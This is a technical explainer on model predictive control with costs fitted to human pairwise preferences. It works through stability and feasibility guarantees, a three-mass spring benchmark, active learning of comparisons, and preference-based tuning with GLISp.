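# Model predictive control with a cost learned from human preferences: which guarantees survive

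## Model predictive control and learning from comparisons

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine or an industrial process by repeatedly planning a short way ahead. At regular intervals, a computer measures the current state of the system, uses a mathematical model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. It carries out only the first action, then measures again and makes a new plan. *Predictive Control for Linear and Hybrid Systems* (Morari, Borrelli and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a 1963 paper by A. I. Propoi. MPC spread through the petrochemical industry in the 1970s, after C. R. Cutler introduced a version of it at Shell. Its applications now include robots, cars, the heating of buildings, and water and power networks.

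The cost is a formula that gives each predicted behaviour a number, with lower numbers for better behaviour. Engineers usually write it by hand. A newer approach fits it to people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better, much as developers train language models on people's preferences between answers. A fitted cost is at best approximately right, but the theorems that make MPC attractive take the cost as given. Which of those theorems still hold when the cost is learned, and what do they then guarantee?

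### One plan per time step

The state x(t) is the list of numbers that describes the system at time t: the positions and speeds of a vehicle, say, or the temperatures of the rooms in a building. The input u(t) is whatever the controller can set, such as a force or a heating power. The dynamics are the rule that turns one state into the next:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

In the standard case the aim is to bring the state to a target and keep it there. Engineers measure everything from the target, so that the target becomes x = 0 with u = 0. At each time t, MPC then looks for the inputs u₀, u₁ and so on, N of them in all, that minimise

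ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … (N terms) + V_f(x_N).

The first predicted state x₀ must equal the measured state, each later state must follow from the previous one by the dynamics, all states and inputs must stay within their limits, and the last state x_N must lie in the terminal set X_f. N is the horizon, ℓ is the stage cost applied to each predicted step, and V_f is the terminal cost. A common stage cost for a system with one state and one input is qx² + ru², where a large q brings the state to the target quickly and a large r keeps the input small. With several states and inputs, the weights become matrices Q and R.

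Ideally, the sum would run forever, but that problem has infinitely many variables, so MPC stops the sum after N steps. The terminal cost replaces the cost of all later steps, and the terminal set replaces the constraints on later states.

The controller computes N inputs but applies only the first, then replans from a new measurement so that it can respond to unexpected events. Morari and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who has planned the fastest line round the track but must revise it on finding another car behind the corner. Replanning changes the behaviour even when the model is perfect and nothing unexpected happens, because each new plan extends one step beyond the previous one. The closed loop, meaning the real system under the replanning controller, can therefore follow a path that no single plan contained. In their simulations, the planned and closed-loop paths differ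 visibly with a horizon of 5 steps and match with a horizon of 20.

Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in their textbook *Model Predictive Control*, point out that limits on inputs are often physical. A valve, for example, cannot open beyond fully open, whatever the controller computes. Limits on states usually express what the operator would like, and a disturbance can make them impossible to meet. Practitioners therefore often soften state limits, allowing violations but adding a penalty for them to the stage cost. The optimisation then always has a solution, but the limit is now part of the cost and is traded off against everything else in it. This is worrying for a safety limit when the cost is learned.

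### A system small enough to compute by hand

Take a system whose state and input are single numbers, with the dynamics

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t),

where both x and u must stay in the interval [−1, 1]. Without control (u = 0) the state doubles at every step. A start at 0.1 leads to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.6, which is outside the limit. Only a start at exactly zero stays put, so the system is unstable.

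The input u = −x holds the state where it is. Applying the full input u = −1 takes the state from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and u = −0.4 then brings it to zero. The state cannot be brought to zero from the edges. At x = 1, the only input that keeps the state within its limit is −1, which leaves it at 1.

Now suppose MPC controls the system with a horizon of one step, the stage cost x² + ru² and the terminal cost x². Minimising ru² + (2x + u)² gives the input u = −2x/(1 + r), and the next state is 2r/(1 + r) times the present one as long as no limit interferes. With r = 0.2 the state shrinks to a third at every step. With r = 3 it grows by half, because inputs are penalised so heavily that the optimal one-step plan uses too little input to stop the growth. From 0.1 the state climbs to 0.76 in five steps, then reaches the limit x = 1 at the sixth and stays there, so the controller never breaks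 a limit but also never brings the state closer to its target.

Lengthening the horizon to two steps, with r still at 3, makes the state converge instead of diverge. Near the target, each state is 6/7 of the one before. The cost of a step and the machine are unchanged. Morari and colleagues chart the same kind of dependence for an unstable system with two states, marking which pairs of horizon and input weight give a stable loop.

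### What an engineer would like to guarantee

Constraint satisfaction means that the real states and inputs respect their limits at all times. In MPC it depends on recursive feasibility: if the optimisation has a solution now, it has one at every later step. Recursive feasibility can fail even with a perfect model and no disturbance. Suppose the state limit in the example were [−2, 2] and the horizon one step. From x = 1.2, the strongest permitted input toward zero gives 1.4, and applying it again gives 1.8. Both states are allowed, but from 1.8 every permitted input leads to 2.6 or more, so the optimisation has no solution. This failure was unavoidable from x = 1.2, because no permitted input can bring a state above 1 back down, but a one-step horizon is too short to detect this.

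A terminal set prevents this if it is control-invariant, meaning that from each of its states some allowed input keeps the next state in the set. The interval [−1, 1] is control-invariant because the input u = −x keeps the state inside it. If the controller had required its last predicted state to lie in this interval, it would have rejected the start at 1.2 immediately. The proof that this requirement is enough extends the previous step's plan by one safe input, using the dynamics and the limits.

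Asymptotic stability means that states that start near the target stay near it and converge to it. The controller with r = 3 and a horizon of one step is recursively feasible but not stable. Stability proofs usually use a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along the closed loop. In MPC this function is usually the optimal cost of the plan, so the shape of the cost matters a great deal for stability.

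Performance is the total cost that the closed loop incurs. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) restates a standard theorem that guarantees all of these properties. The theorem requires a stage cost that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and a terminal cost and terminal set that are compatible with it. Under those conditions, the system stays within its limits, the target is asymptotically stable, and the closed loop's total stage cost over infinite time is no larger than the optimal cost of the first plan.

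The last inequality bounds the cost used inside the controller. If that cost was learned from data, the theorem gives no bound on the true cost, the unknown function that would express what the person who supplied the data wants. An engineer can therefore prove that a controller performs very well on the learned cost even if it performs poorly on the true one. The guarantees also don't cover a wrong model. Rawlings and colleagues warn that uncertainty may push the state out of the region where the optimisation has a solution, or make the loop unstable. That problem also exists with a hand-written cost and needs separate remedies.

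### From judgements to a cost

Writing the cost by hand is hard even for specialists. Rawlings and colleagues concede that good values of Q and R are "not always obvious" and count choosing them among the challenges of industrial practice. For a system with six states and two inputs, the two symmetric matrices have 24 independent entries. The effect of increasing one entry is also hard to predict, as the change of horizon above suggests. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* that there is often no immediate relation between the cost's parameters and the closed-loop behaviour.

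Automatic tuning helps if somebody can write down a measure of good behaviour, but often nobody can. An experienced operator may see at once that one run of a plant is better than another without being able to express the reason as a formula. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) use this ability. They assume that the operator applies some underlying preference, "consciously or unconsciously", and ask the operator only to compare runs.

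A pairwise comparison is one such verdict, in which a person looks at two trajectories, each a record of states and inputs over time, and marks the better one. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), people watched two short film clips and could also rate them equally good or say they could not tell. In the MPC version, both trajectories start from the same state. El Hasnaouy and colleagues explain that a trajectory that starts at the target and stays there beats almost any other, and learning this does not show how well a controller handled a difficult start.

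People contradict themselves, so a method of fitting has to allow for errors. *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (2025) does it with slack variables that absorb the occasional inconsistent answer. The more common device is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which treats each answer as partly random. Write σ(A) for the total cost of trajectory A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(σ(A) − σ(B))).

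If the two costs are equal, the probability is one half. It rises to 0.73 if A's cost is lower by 1, and to 0.95 if it is lower by 3. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

To fit σ, one chooses its parameters so that the predicted probabilities match the answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. With p = 1 if the person preferred A and p = 0 otherwise, and with P for the predicted probability, the loss for one comparison is

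−p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P).

The loss is large for a confident wrong prediction and almost zero for a confident right one. The fit minimises the average loss over all comparisons, usually plus a small penalty on large parameters. As *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out, this amounts to finding the cost under which the observed answers are most likely. It also assumes that the answers came from such a model, with an unobservable true cost (or, with the sign reversed, a true reward). *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes this as the typical assumption of the field.

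Krupa and colleagues use a classifier that gives each trajectory its own number σ and compares two trajectories only by the difference in σ, whereas an ordinary classifier would take both trajectories together and return a probability. This design lets MPC minimise σ directly, with the dynamics, limits and terminal set unchanged. They add that for a general σ, such as a neural network, the resulting controller does not guarantee stability.

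The one-dimensional system is enough to show a fit from beginning to end. Here are three ways of handling the start x = 0.5 over two steps:

| Trajectory | Inputs | States that follow | Sum of x² | Sum of u² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hold | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ease | −0.75, −0.5 | 0.25, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.8125 |

Let the cost be q times the sum of x² plus r times the sum of u². The starting state is the same in all three rows, so its own cost can stay out. Suppose that a person judges each of two pairs ten times, preferring Stop to Hold 8 times and Ease to Stop 6 times. The Bradley–Terry model reproduces these frequencies when the cost differences equal the logarithms of the odds:

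σ(Hold) − σ(Stop) = 0.5q − 0.5r = log(8/2) = 1.386

σ(Stop) − σ(Ease) = 0.1875r − 0.0625q = log(6/4) = 0.405

The solution is q = 7.40 and r = 4.63. The average loss falls from 0.693, the value for pure guessing, to 0.587. The learned cost gives the same ranking as the person in 14 of the 20 comparisons, a label accuracy of 70%. No cost could match more of these answers, because the other six contradict the majority answer for the same pair.

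A two-step MPC with these weights applies u = −0.80 at x = 0.5 and plans to pass through 0.20 and 0.15. This plan has the lowest cost under a formula fitted to judgements of three other plans, but nobody judged this one. An optimiser always searches for the plan that minimises the fitted cost, whether or not anyone has judged it.

Twenty answers determine the weights poorly. If the person had preferred Ease to Stop 5 times instead of 6, the fit would give q = 4.16 and r = 1.39, and the ratio r/q would drop from 0.63 to 0.33. But the input at x = 0.5 would only move from −0.80 to −0.86, so in this case the behaviour is much better determined than the weights. Unanimous answers cause a different problem. If the person had chosen Stop over Hold all ten times, a larger difference in cost would always fit better, and only the penalty on large parameters would keep the weights finite.

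### What no number of comparisons can settle

More data would cure the uncertainty in the ratio. Some other features of the cost stay open however many people answer.

Scale is the simplest. Doubling q and r in the fitted cost changes no ranking, and MPC still applies −0.80. It does change the predicted frequency of each answer, and Stop would now beat Hold in 94% of judgements instead of 80%. So the scale can be inferred only from how often people err, and only if they err in the way that the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) concludes that noisy comparisons contain more information than perfect ones, which reveal only order. It also cautions that this depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, so I would not rely on it with real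 people and a few hundred labels.

Preference labels also cannot identify a cost term that depends only on the starting state. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same state, so the term cancels in the difference between their costs. The term does not affect MPC's choice of inputs, because MPC also compares only plans that start from the same state. But a stability proof compares the optimal cost at one state with the optimal cost at the next, and the labels provide no information about that comparison.

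The same freedom lets cost move between time steps. Choose any function Φ of the state, add Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) to each stage cost, and subtract Φ from the terminal cost. Over the whole trajectory, these changes sum to −Φ(x₀), which depends only on the starting state. All rankings and inputs therefore stay the same, even though the stage cost can look completely different. In the one-dimensional system, take the stage cost x² + u² and Φ(x) = 5x². At x = 0.6 with u = −1, the original stage cost is 1.36 and the altered one is −0.24, which violates the standard stability theorem's condition that the stage cost be positive away from the target. Comparisons of whole trajectories cannot distinguish the two costs, so an engineer who insists on the form qx² + ru² with positive weights is assuming that the condition holds.

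Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards in systems with finitely many states, where the shift is called potential shaping. They allow comparisons between different starting states, so Φ must take the same value at every starting state. They add that comparisons don't constrain the cost of steps that no trajectory can contain. This limit also applies to control.

A cost can also be learned from demonstrations, as in inverse optimal control and the closely related inverse reinforcement learning. An expert drives the car or runs the plant, and the method searches for a cost under which that behaviour would be optimal or nearly optimal. The expert must be able to perform the task well, whereas comparisons only require someone who can recognise a better performance. Demonstrations also leave more ambiguity about the cost. Skalse and colleagues found that the trajectories of a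 perfectly optimal expert determine the reward less closely than almost any other source they studied, because they contain no information about how the rejected alternatives rank against each other.

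## Three masses on springs: a quadratic cost learned from compared trajectories

Krupa and colleagues tested their method on a simulated machine with three blocks in a row, joined by springs. The controller pushes the two outer blocks to bring all three to rest at their central positions. The state consists of the positions p₁, p₂, p₃ and velocities v₁, v₂, v₃, and the input is the two forces. The machine comes from *A sparse ADMM-based solver for linear MPC subject to terminal quadratic constraint* (2021), an earlier paper with Krupa as first author. The outer blocks weigh 1 kg each and the middle one 0.5 kg, each spring has a stiffness of 2 newtons per metre, and the controller acts every 0.2 seconds.

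### The blocks without a controller

The one-dimensional system of the previous section runs away from its target unless something controls it. The blocks behave better. Springs also tie the outer blocks to walls on either side, so without a controller the accelerations are

v̇₁ = 2(p₂ − 2p₁), v̇₂ = 4(p₁ + p₃ − 2p₂), v̇₃ = 2(p₂ − 2p₃).

These equations contain no friction, so every free motion is a mixture of three oscillations of constant amplitude, with periods of 5.1, 3.1 and 1.9 seconds. Blocks that start near the target therefore stay near it but never converge to it, which means the target is stable but not asymptotically stable.

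This makes the machine an easier test than the one-dimensional system, which had states from which no permitted input could recover. Forces that push against the blocks' motion remove energy, so even weak forces can bring the blocks to rest from any start, given enough time. But a controller can also add energy by pushing with the motion, so a controller with a bad cost can still perform worse than no control at all.

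### A classifier that becomes a controller

The learned cost of a trajectory is quadratic:

σ = the sum over N steps of xᵀQx + uᵀRu,

where Q is a symmetric 6 × 6 matrix, R is a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, and the training chooses the entries of both. An unrestricted fit could produce a matrix for which some states have a negative cost. MPC would then steer towards those states, and without limits on the state the cost of a plan might have no minimum.

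Krupa and colleagues prevent this with a Cholesky decomposition. They write Q as LLᵀ, where L is a matrix with zeros above its diagonal, and train the entries of L. With two states, L has the rows (a, 0) and (b, c), and the cost of a state becomes

xᵀQx = (ax₁ + bx₂)² + (cx₂)².

This sum of squares is never negative, and it is zero only at the target as long as a and c are not zero. Keeping the diagonal entries of L above a small positive number, here 0.01, guarantees this, and training can choose the other entries freely. The same constraint applies to R. A lower bound on the first diagonal entry of Q also restricts the overall scale of the cost, which rankings alone cannot determine.

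The encoding makes the stage cost positive away from the target, as the standard stability theorem requires, and makes each MPC problem convex, so a solver can reliably find the best plan. The theorem also requires a terminal cost and a terminal set, which the encoding does not supply. In these experiments, the summed cost leaves out even the last predicted state. The last force in every plan can change only that state, so it is zero unless a constraint requires otherwise.

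Krupa and colleagues fit Q and R to the labels with the loss from the previous section and use the same σ in the MPC. By construction, the trained classifier ranks the resulting plan at least as high as every other permitted plan, but this would be true of any σ, including a bad one. Whether the person would also prefer the plan depends on the data, and they describe the person's agreement only as "the hope" if the dataset is rich enough.

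### When the right answer is within reach

All the preferences in the experiments came from a formula rather than from people, with no errors or ties. The learning program was told only which trajectory was preferred in each comparison. In the first experiment the formula was a quadratic cost, with a weight of 40 on each squared position, 5 on each squared velocity and 0.2 on each squared force. The learned cost had the same form, so some choice of Q and R would predict every preference correctly.

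Krupa and colleagues used linear-quadratic regulators (LQRs) to generate the trajectories for comparison. An LQR minimises a quadratic cost over an infinite horizon and ignores limits, which reduces it to a fixed rule, u = −Kx. They ran 50 LQRs, each with random weights and a random start, and drew random pairs from the runs. The diagonal weights lay between 0.1 and 10, so the ratio of a position weight to a force weight was at most 100. The ratio in the true cost is 200, so the method had to find a cost outside the range that had produced its data.

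The resulting MPC had a horizon of 10 steps and a limit of 1 on each force. Krupa and colleagues tested it in 200 simulations of 30 steps and computed the true cost of each simulation. The table gives these costs as multiples of the average cost for an MPC with the true weights.

| Cost used in the MPC | Label accuracy on 500 test pairs | Average true cost | Highest true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | – | 1.000 | 4.426 |
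| Random weights | 82.6% | 1.833 | 10.532 |
| Learned from 20 pairs | 92.0% | 1.355 | 5.491 |
| Learned from 60 pairs | 94.8% | 1.108 | 4.598 |
| Learned from 100 pairs | 95.0% | 1.230 | 5.192 |
| Learned from 400 pairs | 99.4% | 1.043 | 4.536 |
| Learned from 1,000 pairs | 99.8% | 1.013 | 4.404 |

With 1,000 pairs, the learned cost correctly predicted 499 of the 500 test answers, and the controller's runs had a 1.3% higher cost than with the true weights. Each fit took less than two seconds on a laptop, so most of the effort is in collecting the labels. Even 20 pairs removed more than half of the excess cost of random weights.

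More training pairs did not always produce a better controller. The cost learned from 100 pairs predicted one more test answer correctly than the cost learned from 60, but its controller's excess cost relative to the true weights was twice as large, 23% against 11%. Accuracy on 500 test pairs is evidently too coarse a measure for choosing between two controllers of this quality.

The learned matrices were often quite different from the true ones. The true Q is diagonal, whereas the learned ones typically had large off-diagonal entries, but this did little harm in this experiment.

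### Why random weights already score 83%

With random weights, before any learning, the quadratic cost predicted 82.6% of the answers. This is probably because the two runs in a pair came from different starting states, and a run that starts close to the target has a low cost under almost any quadratic cost function. If the starting state doubles, the cost of an LQR run quadruples.

The cost of a run depends heavily on its starting state. Among the 200 runs that used the controller with the true weights, the highest cost was 82 times the lowest. Switching from true to random weights raised the average cost by a factor of only 1.8. Most labels therefore reflect which run had the easier start. The untrained baseline already has a label accuracy of 83%, so reaching 92% is a smaller improvement than it would be from a baseline of 50%.

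El Hasnaouy and colleagues later paired only runs that started from the same state, because when one run starts from an easier state, a preference for it is little evidence that its controller is better. Such pairs also resemble the choice MPC makes at every step, which is among trajectories that all start from the current state.

A second weakness of the test set is that it may overlap with the training set. Krupa and colleagues do not say whether the test pairs came from fresh runs. Fifty runs form only 1,225 different pairs, but the largest training set had 1,000 pairs and the test set had 500. If the test pairs came from the same 50 runs and neither set contained repeats, at least 275 test pairs were also in that training set. The 200 simulations used new random starts, so the 1.3% figure is better evidence than the 99.8%.

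For each number of training pairs, the researchers trained 20 costs from different initial values and also used accuracy on the test pairs to choose which one to keep, so the reported accuracy is the best of 20. With a real operator, this selection would also need answers to the 500 test pairs, so the cost "learned from 20 pairs" would require 520 answers.

### A preference for settling quickly

An operator is unlikely to have a quadratic formula in mind, so in the second experiment the preferred run was the one that settled sooner, with ties going to the run with the smaller peak force. A run has settled once the combined distance of the blocks from their targets (the norm of the three positions) falls to 0.1 or below and stays there.

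No quadratic cost can reproduce this rule exactly, because the rule ignores how far the blocks stray before they settle, while a quadratic cost counts every deviation at every step. Krupa and colleagues still learned a quadratic cost, which they fitted to LQR runs of 15 steps. They also removed the force limits from the MPC so that the blocks could settle faster.

They then repeated the experiment without the rule on peak force, leaving out pairs of trajectories that settled at the same step. In the table below, settling times are in steps of 0.2 seconds, and peak force is the largest force in each run, averaged over 200 runs.

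| Cost used in the MPC | Label accuracy | Median / longest settling time | Peak force | Median / longest, without force rule | Peak force, without force rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 83.2% | 10 / 21 | 0.52 | 10 / 21 | 0.52 |
| 20 pairs | 90.6% | 16 / over 30 | 0.51 | 10 / 16 | 1.53 |
| 100 pairs | 93.6% | 9 / 14 | 3.21 | 7 / 9 | 3.06 |
| 400 pairs | 94.8% | 9 / 17 | 2.38 | 5 / 9 | 5.48 |
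| 1,000 pairs | 94.2% | 8 / 11 | 2.38 | 5 / 6 | 6.38 |

Twenty labelled pairs raised the cost's accuracy at predicting which of two runs settles sooner from 83.2% to 90.6%. But the controller that minimised this cost had a median settling time of 16 steps, compared with 10 for one with random weights. In at least one run, the blocks had still not settled when the simulation ended after 30 steps.

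Krupa and colleagues report one selected cost for each dataset size, so it is unclear how often this would happen. A different set of 20 pairs might have given a better controller, and with 20 yes-or-no answers for 24 parameters, large variation between sets is to be expected. But accuracy and behaviour also moved in opposite directions for the larger datasets in the table. Between 100 and 400 pairs, the accuracy rose but the longest settling time increased from 14 steps to 17. Between 400 and 1,000 pairs, the accuracy fell slightly but the settling times improved.

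The method did work with more data, especially without the rule on peak force. Without that rule, the median halved from 10 steps to 5, but the forces were about twelve times as large, as expected when nothing in the preference discourages large forces. With the rule, the median was still 8 even with 1,000 pairs, while the LQR runs that supplied the training data had a median of 6. These two medians are only roughly comparable, because the training runs stopped at 15 steps and the simulations at 30, but they don't suggest that the controller outperformed the runs it learned from.

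### Ranking runs and choosing plans

Label accuracy measures how well σ ranks the completed runs in the data, each of which followed a fixed rule, u = −Kx. MPC uses σ to choose among predicted plans. In the second experiment, a plan consisted of 30 numbers, two forces for each of 15 steps, and most such plans look nothing like what an LQR would do. The closed-loop trajectory differs from both the labelled runs and the plans, because it is made of the beginnings of many plans. A cost can therefore rank the labelled runs almost perfectly and still assign low cost to bad plans.

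The peak forces suggest how far the controllers moved from their data. Krupa and colleagues do not report the peak forces in the labelled runs. If these were similar to the 0.52 of the MPC with random weights, the controllers learned from 1,000 pairs used forces roughly five to twelve times larger than in typical labelled runs. The settling times still improved, so leaving the range of the data is not always harmful, but nobody could have known from the labels beforehand that they would improve.

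The blocks also provide an example in which two costs agree about almost every label and produce opposite behaviour. Suppose the outer blocks move in opposite directions while the middle one stands still. A single position p and a single velocity v then describe the motion. With a force F on one outer block and −F on the other, the acceleration is −4p + F. Compare these two stage costs:

A: p² + v² + 0.01F²

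B: p² − 1.8pv + v² + 0.01F²

Costs A and B are both positive everywhere except at the target, so the Cholesky encoding permits both. They differ only in the pv term. Velocity is the rate of change of position, so pv is the rate of change of p²/2. The sum of pv over a run, multiplied by the step length, is therefore approximately half the final p² minus half the initial p², regardless of the path. If two runs start in the same state and both end at rest on the target, the pv term is nearly the same for both, so A and B will rank nearly all such pairs alike. This is the shift of cost between time steps from the previous section, with Φ proportional to p².

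Suppose an MPC looks one step ahead and minimises either p² + v² (cost A) or p² − 1.8pv + v² (cost B) at the next state, plus 0.01F². With cost A, the motion eventually shrinks by 6% per step. With cost B, it grows by 14% per step, although the blocks would swing at constant amplitude with the controller switched off. For a given p, cost B is lowest at v = 0.9p, where the blocks move away from the target, and faster the farther out they are. Over a complete run, high costs later would offset this low cost, but a one-step plan doesn't include them.

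A plan of 10 or 15 steps covers much more of the later motion, so the failure is less likely in the controllers that Krupa and colleagues tested. Their labelled pairs also differed in starting state, and some runs may have ended before the blocks came to rest, so their data contained more information about such terms than the example assumes. Still, this kind of ambiguity may be one reason the learned matrices had such large off-diagonal entries. Whether those entries matter depends on the horizon and cannot be judged from label accuracy.

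### Stability and limits in these experiments

Krupa and colleagues warn that MPC with a general σ "does not guarantee stability of the closed-loop system", referring mainly to costs such as neural networks. The standard theorem also does not cover the controllers with quadratic costs in the experiments, because they had no terminal cost or terminal set. The evidence that these controllers settle consists of 200 six-second simulations in which the prediction model was exact.

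A terminal set adds little computing time for this machine, so computing time does not explain why it was missing. The controller in *A sparse ADMM-based solver for linear MPC subject to terminal quadratic constraint* required the last predicted state to lie in an ellipsoid around the target. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, it took 0.30 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 0.26 for a similar solver without the terminal set. To restore the standard guarantee, an engineer could combine a learned quadratic cost with such a set and a terminal cost recomputed from the learned weights.

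The 2021 controller also had to keep each block within 3 decimetres of the centre on one side, and the middle block reached that limit in its simulation. The preference experiments dropped all limits on the state and kept only those on the forces. Every sequence of permitted forces is then a valid plan, so the optimisation always has a solution and recursive feasibility holds for every learned cost. The experiments therefore could not test recursive feasibility or show how a controller with a poorly learned cost behaves near a state limit.

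The force limit in the first experiment, by contrast, kept every force at or below 1, however unreliable the learned cost was. In the settling experiment, which had no such limit, the peak force averaged 6.38. If a real machine's actuators could deliver only 1, the engineer would have to include that limit in the constraints, because the labels would not have revealed it.

### Choosing which runs to compare

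Because hundreds of comparisons are a lot to ask of an operator, El Hasnaouy and colleagues let the learning program choose which comparisons to request, an approach called active learning. They kept the three blocks and the preference for quick settling, but they now started both runs in a pair from the same state, limited each force to 2, and counted a run as settled only within a distance of 0.05. They also lengthened the horizon to 30 steps, which should bring the planned and closed-loop trajectories closer together, and added a weight on the last predicted state to the cost. They still left out a terminal set to keep the exposition simple.

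Both strategies begin with 20 labelled pairs of trajectories from ten MPC controllers with random weights. Both then add 20 more preference queries, one at a time, and refit the cost after each answer.

The pool-based strategy picks its questions from 280 existing pairs of runs. It scores each pair by multiplying its uncertainty by its diversity. The uncertainty is 0.5 − |P − 0.5|, where P is the probability, predicted from the current cost, that the first run wins. It is highest, at 0.5, when both runs are equally likely to win, and falls to 0.05 when P is 0.05 or 0.95. The diversity measures how different the pair is from all pairs labelled so far, plus how different its two runs are from each other.

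The last part is necessary because two nearly identical runs have nearly equal costs under any cost function. The predicted probability that one is preferred is then close to one half, so the uncertainty is high, but the answer would provide almost no information. El Hasnaouy and colleagues found that using both kinds of difference generally worked better than using only one.

The query-synthesis strategy creates new runs by choosing a starting state far from all earlier ones and simulating two controllers from there, the MPC with the current learned cost and one drawn at random from a collection of earlier controllers. The preference between the two runs is added to the data, and the newly fitted controller joins the collection. This addresses part of the mismatch between the labelled runs and the behaviour of the learned controller. If the current cost leads to slow or violent motion, the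 next comparison includes a run with that motion, which can lose. The comparison still covers only what the controller did, not the other plans it evaluated. El Hasnaouy and colleagues also warn that the strategy can get stuck because it does not encourage exploring different behaviour.

They compared both controllers, each trained on 40 labelled pairs, with one trained on all 300 (the initial 20 and the whole pool). The settling times from 200 new starting states were as follows.

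| Training data | Average settling time | Longest settling time | Preferred to the 300-pair controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pairs | 8.86 steps | 17 steps | – |
| 40 pairs, pool-based | 8.48 steps | 13 steps | 101 of 200 starts |
| 40 pairs, query synthesis | 9.55 steps | 19 steps | 98 of 200 starts |

Controllers trained on 40 well-chosen pairs were about as good as one trained on 300. Query synthesis settled somewhat more slowly and won 61 of its 98 comparisons on the peak-force rule, after tying on settling time. Both strategies did better than adding 20 randomly picked pairs. The table gives no evidence that labeling the learned controller's own runs is better than selecting carefully from old ones. However, it reports only one outcome per strategy, and the pool already contained runs by MPC controllers rather than LQR runs.

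The count of 40 leaves out the judgements needed to choose between controllers. After each new answer, El Hasnaouy and colleagues fitted the cost twice, from two initial values, and simulated both resulting controllers from ten fixed starting states. They kept the controller whose longest settling time was shorter. This choice used the true criterion, which only the operator would know in a real application. They acknowledge that in practice a person would have to compare the two controllers each time. That would add at least 20 comparisons to the 40, and more if one pair of runs is not enough to judge a controller.

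## Driving and other controllers tuned by comparing whole runs

A controller can also be tuned using only a person's comparisons of finished controllers, which are just an extra step in the method of El Hasnaouy and colleagues. The engineer writes the cost by hand, for example as squared tracking errors plus squared changes of input, but leaves a few of its numbers unset. The controller runs with one choice of these numbers and then with another, a person says which run was better, and an algorithm proposes the next choice.

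Here θ stands for the controller's numbers left to tune, which can include the weights, the horizon and the time between control steps, and J(θ) is how bad the person finds the run that θ produces. Nobody can compute J, and the algorithm learns only which of two runs has the lower J. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) describes controller tuning in general as black-box optimisation. Someone must be able to observe how well a run went, and θ must affect the result, but the algorithm needs no equations for the machine or the controller. The review covers 110 studies that tuned physical machines with Bayesian optimisation, which is one family of black-box algorithms.

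In these methods, the learned function stays outside the controller and only helps to choose θ. If it overrates a setting, the controller runs with that setting, the person marks the run as worse, and the next fit corrects the error. A cost trained as a trajectory classifier instead goes inside the MPC, which minimises it over plans that nobody has judged.

### How GLISp chooses the next trial

Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020), in *Preference-based MPC calibration*, tuned MPC with GLISp, an algorithm by Bemporad and Piga. GLISp starts with a few settings spread over the permitted range. The controller runs with each, and a person compares each run with the best so far.

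GLISp then fits a surrogate, a formula that stands in for the unknown J:

Ĵ(θ) = β₁φ(θ, θ₁) + … + β_Nφ(θ, θ_N).

Each φ is a bump centred on one of the N tested settings, for example 1/(1 + (εD)²), where D is the squared distance from that setting and ε controls the width. A negative β turns the bump into a dip.

Every answer becomes an inequality. If θ₁ beat θ₂, the fit requires

Ĵ(θ₁) ≤ Ĵ(θ₂) − m + s,

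where m is a small fixed margin and s ≥ 0 is a slack variable for inconsistent answers. For a tie, the two values may differ by at most m + s. The fit minimises the total slack plus a small multiple of the sum of the β², which is a convex problem with a single solution.

The setting with the lowest Ĵ is not necessarily the best one to try next, because the surrogate may be wrong where there have been no trials. GLISp therefore minimises

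Ĵ(θ)/ΔĴ − δz(θ).

ΔĴ is the range of the surrogate over the tested settings. The function z is zero at every tested setting and grows with distance from all of them, so a larger δ makes the search try settings farther from those already tested. The controller runs with the chosen setting, the person compares the run with the best so far, and the algorithm fits the surrogate again.

The one-dimensional system whose state doubles at every step without control illustrates both steps. A one-step MPC with input weight r multiplies the state by 2r/(1 + r) at every step. Suppose r is the only parameter being tuned, it ranges from 0.01 to 10, and distances between its values are measured on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The first three trials use r = 0.1, 1 and 10. With r = 0.1 the state soon reaches the target, with r = 1 it stays where it started, and with r = 10 it grows until it hits its limit.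 A person who wants the state at the target prefers the first run to the other two.

With ε = 1, the fitted surrogate equals −0.32m, 0.68m and 0.95m at the three settings. Nobody compared r = 1 with r = 10, but the surrogate ranks r = 1 higher because it is nearer to the winner. This ranking happens to be correct, although the algorithm has no information about the dynamics. The surrogate is lowest at about r = 0.03, which would be the next trial with δ = 0. With δ = 0.3, the value Zhu and colleagues used, the next trial is at the edge of the range, r = 0.01.

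### A reactor and an overtaking car

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on two simulated tasks, each with 50 runs and 49 comparisons. The first author judged all of them.

The first task was to control a stirred tank in which a chemical reaction releases heat. MPC adjusted the coolant temperature to lower the reactant's concentration from 8.56 to 2 kilomoles per cubic metre. GLISp tuned the time between control steps, the horizon and the penalty on changes in coolant temperature. The judge looked for a fast change to the new concentration, a final value within 3% of the target and moderate use of the coolant.

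For comparison, they wrote a numerical score with terms for duration, coolant changes and final error, and minimised it automatically over another 50 runs. The two controllers behaved similarly. But they had designed the score through several rounds of trial and error, guided by the same judge's preferences, and the 50 runs do not include those rounds.

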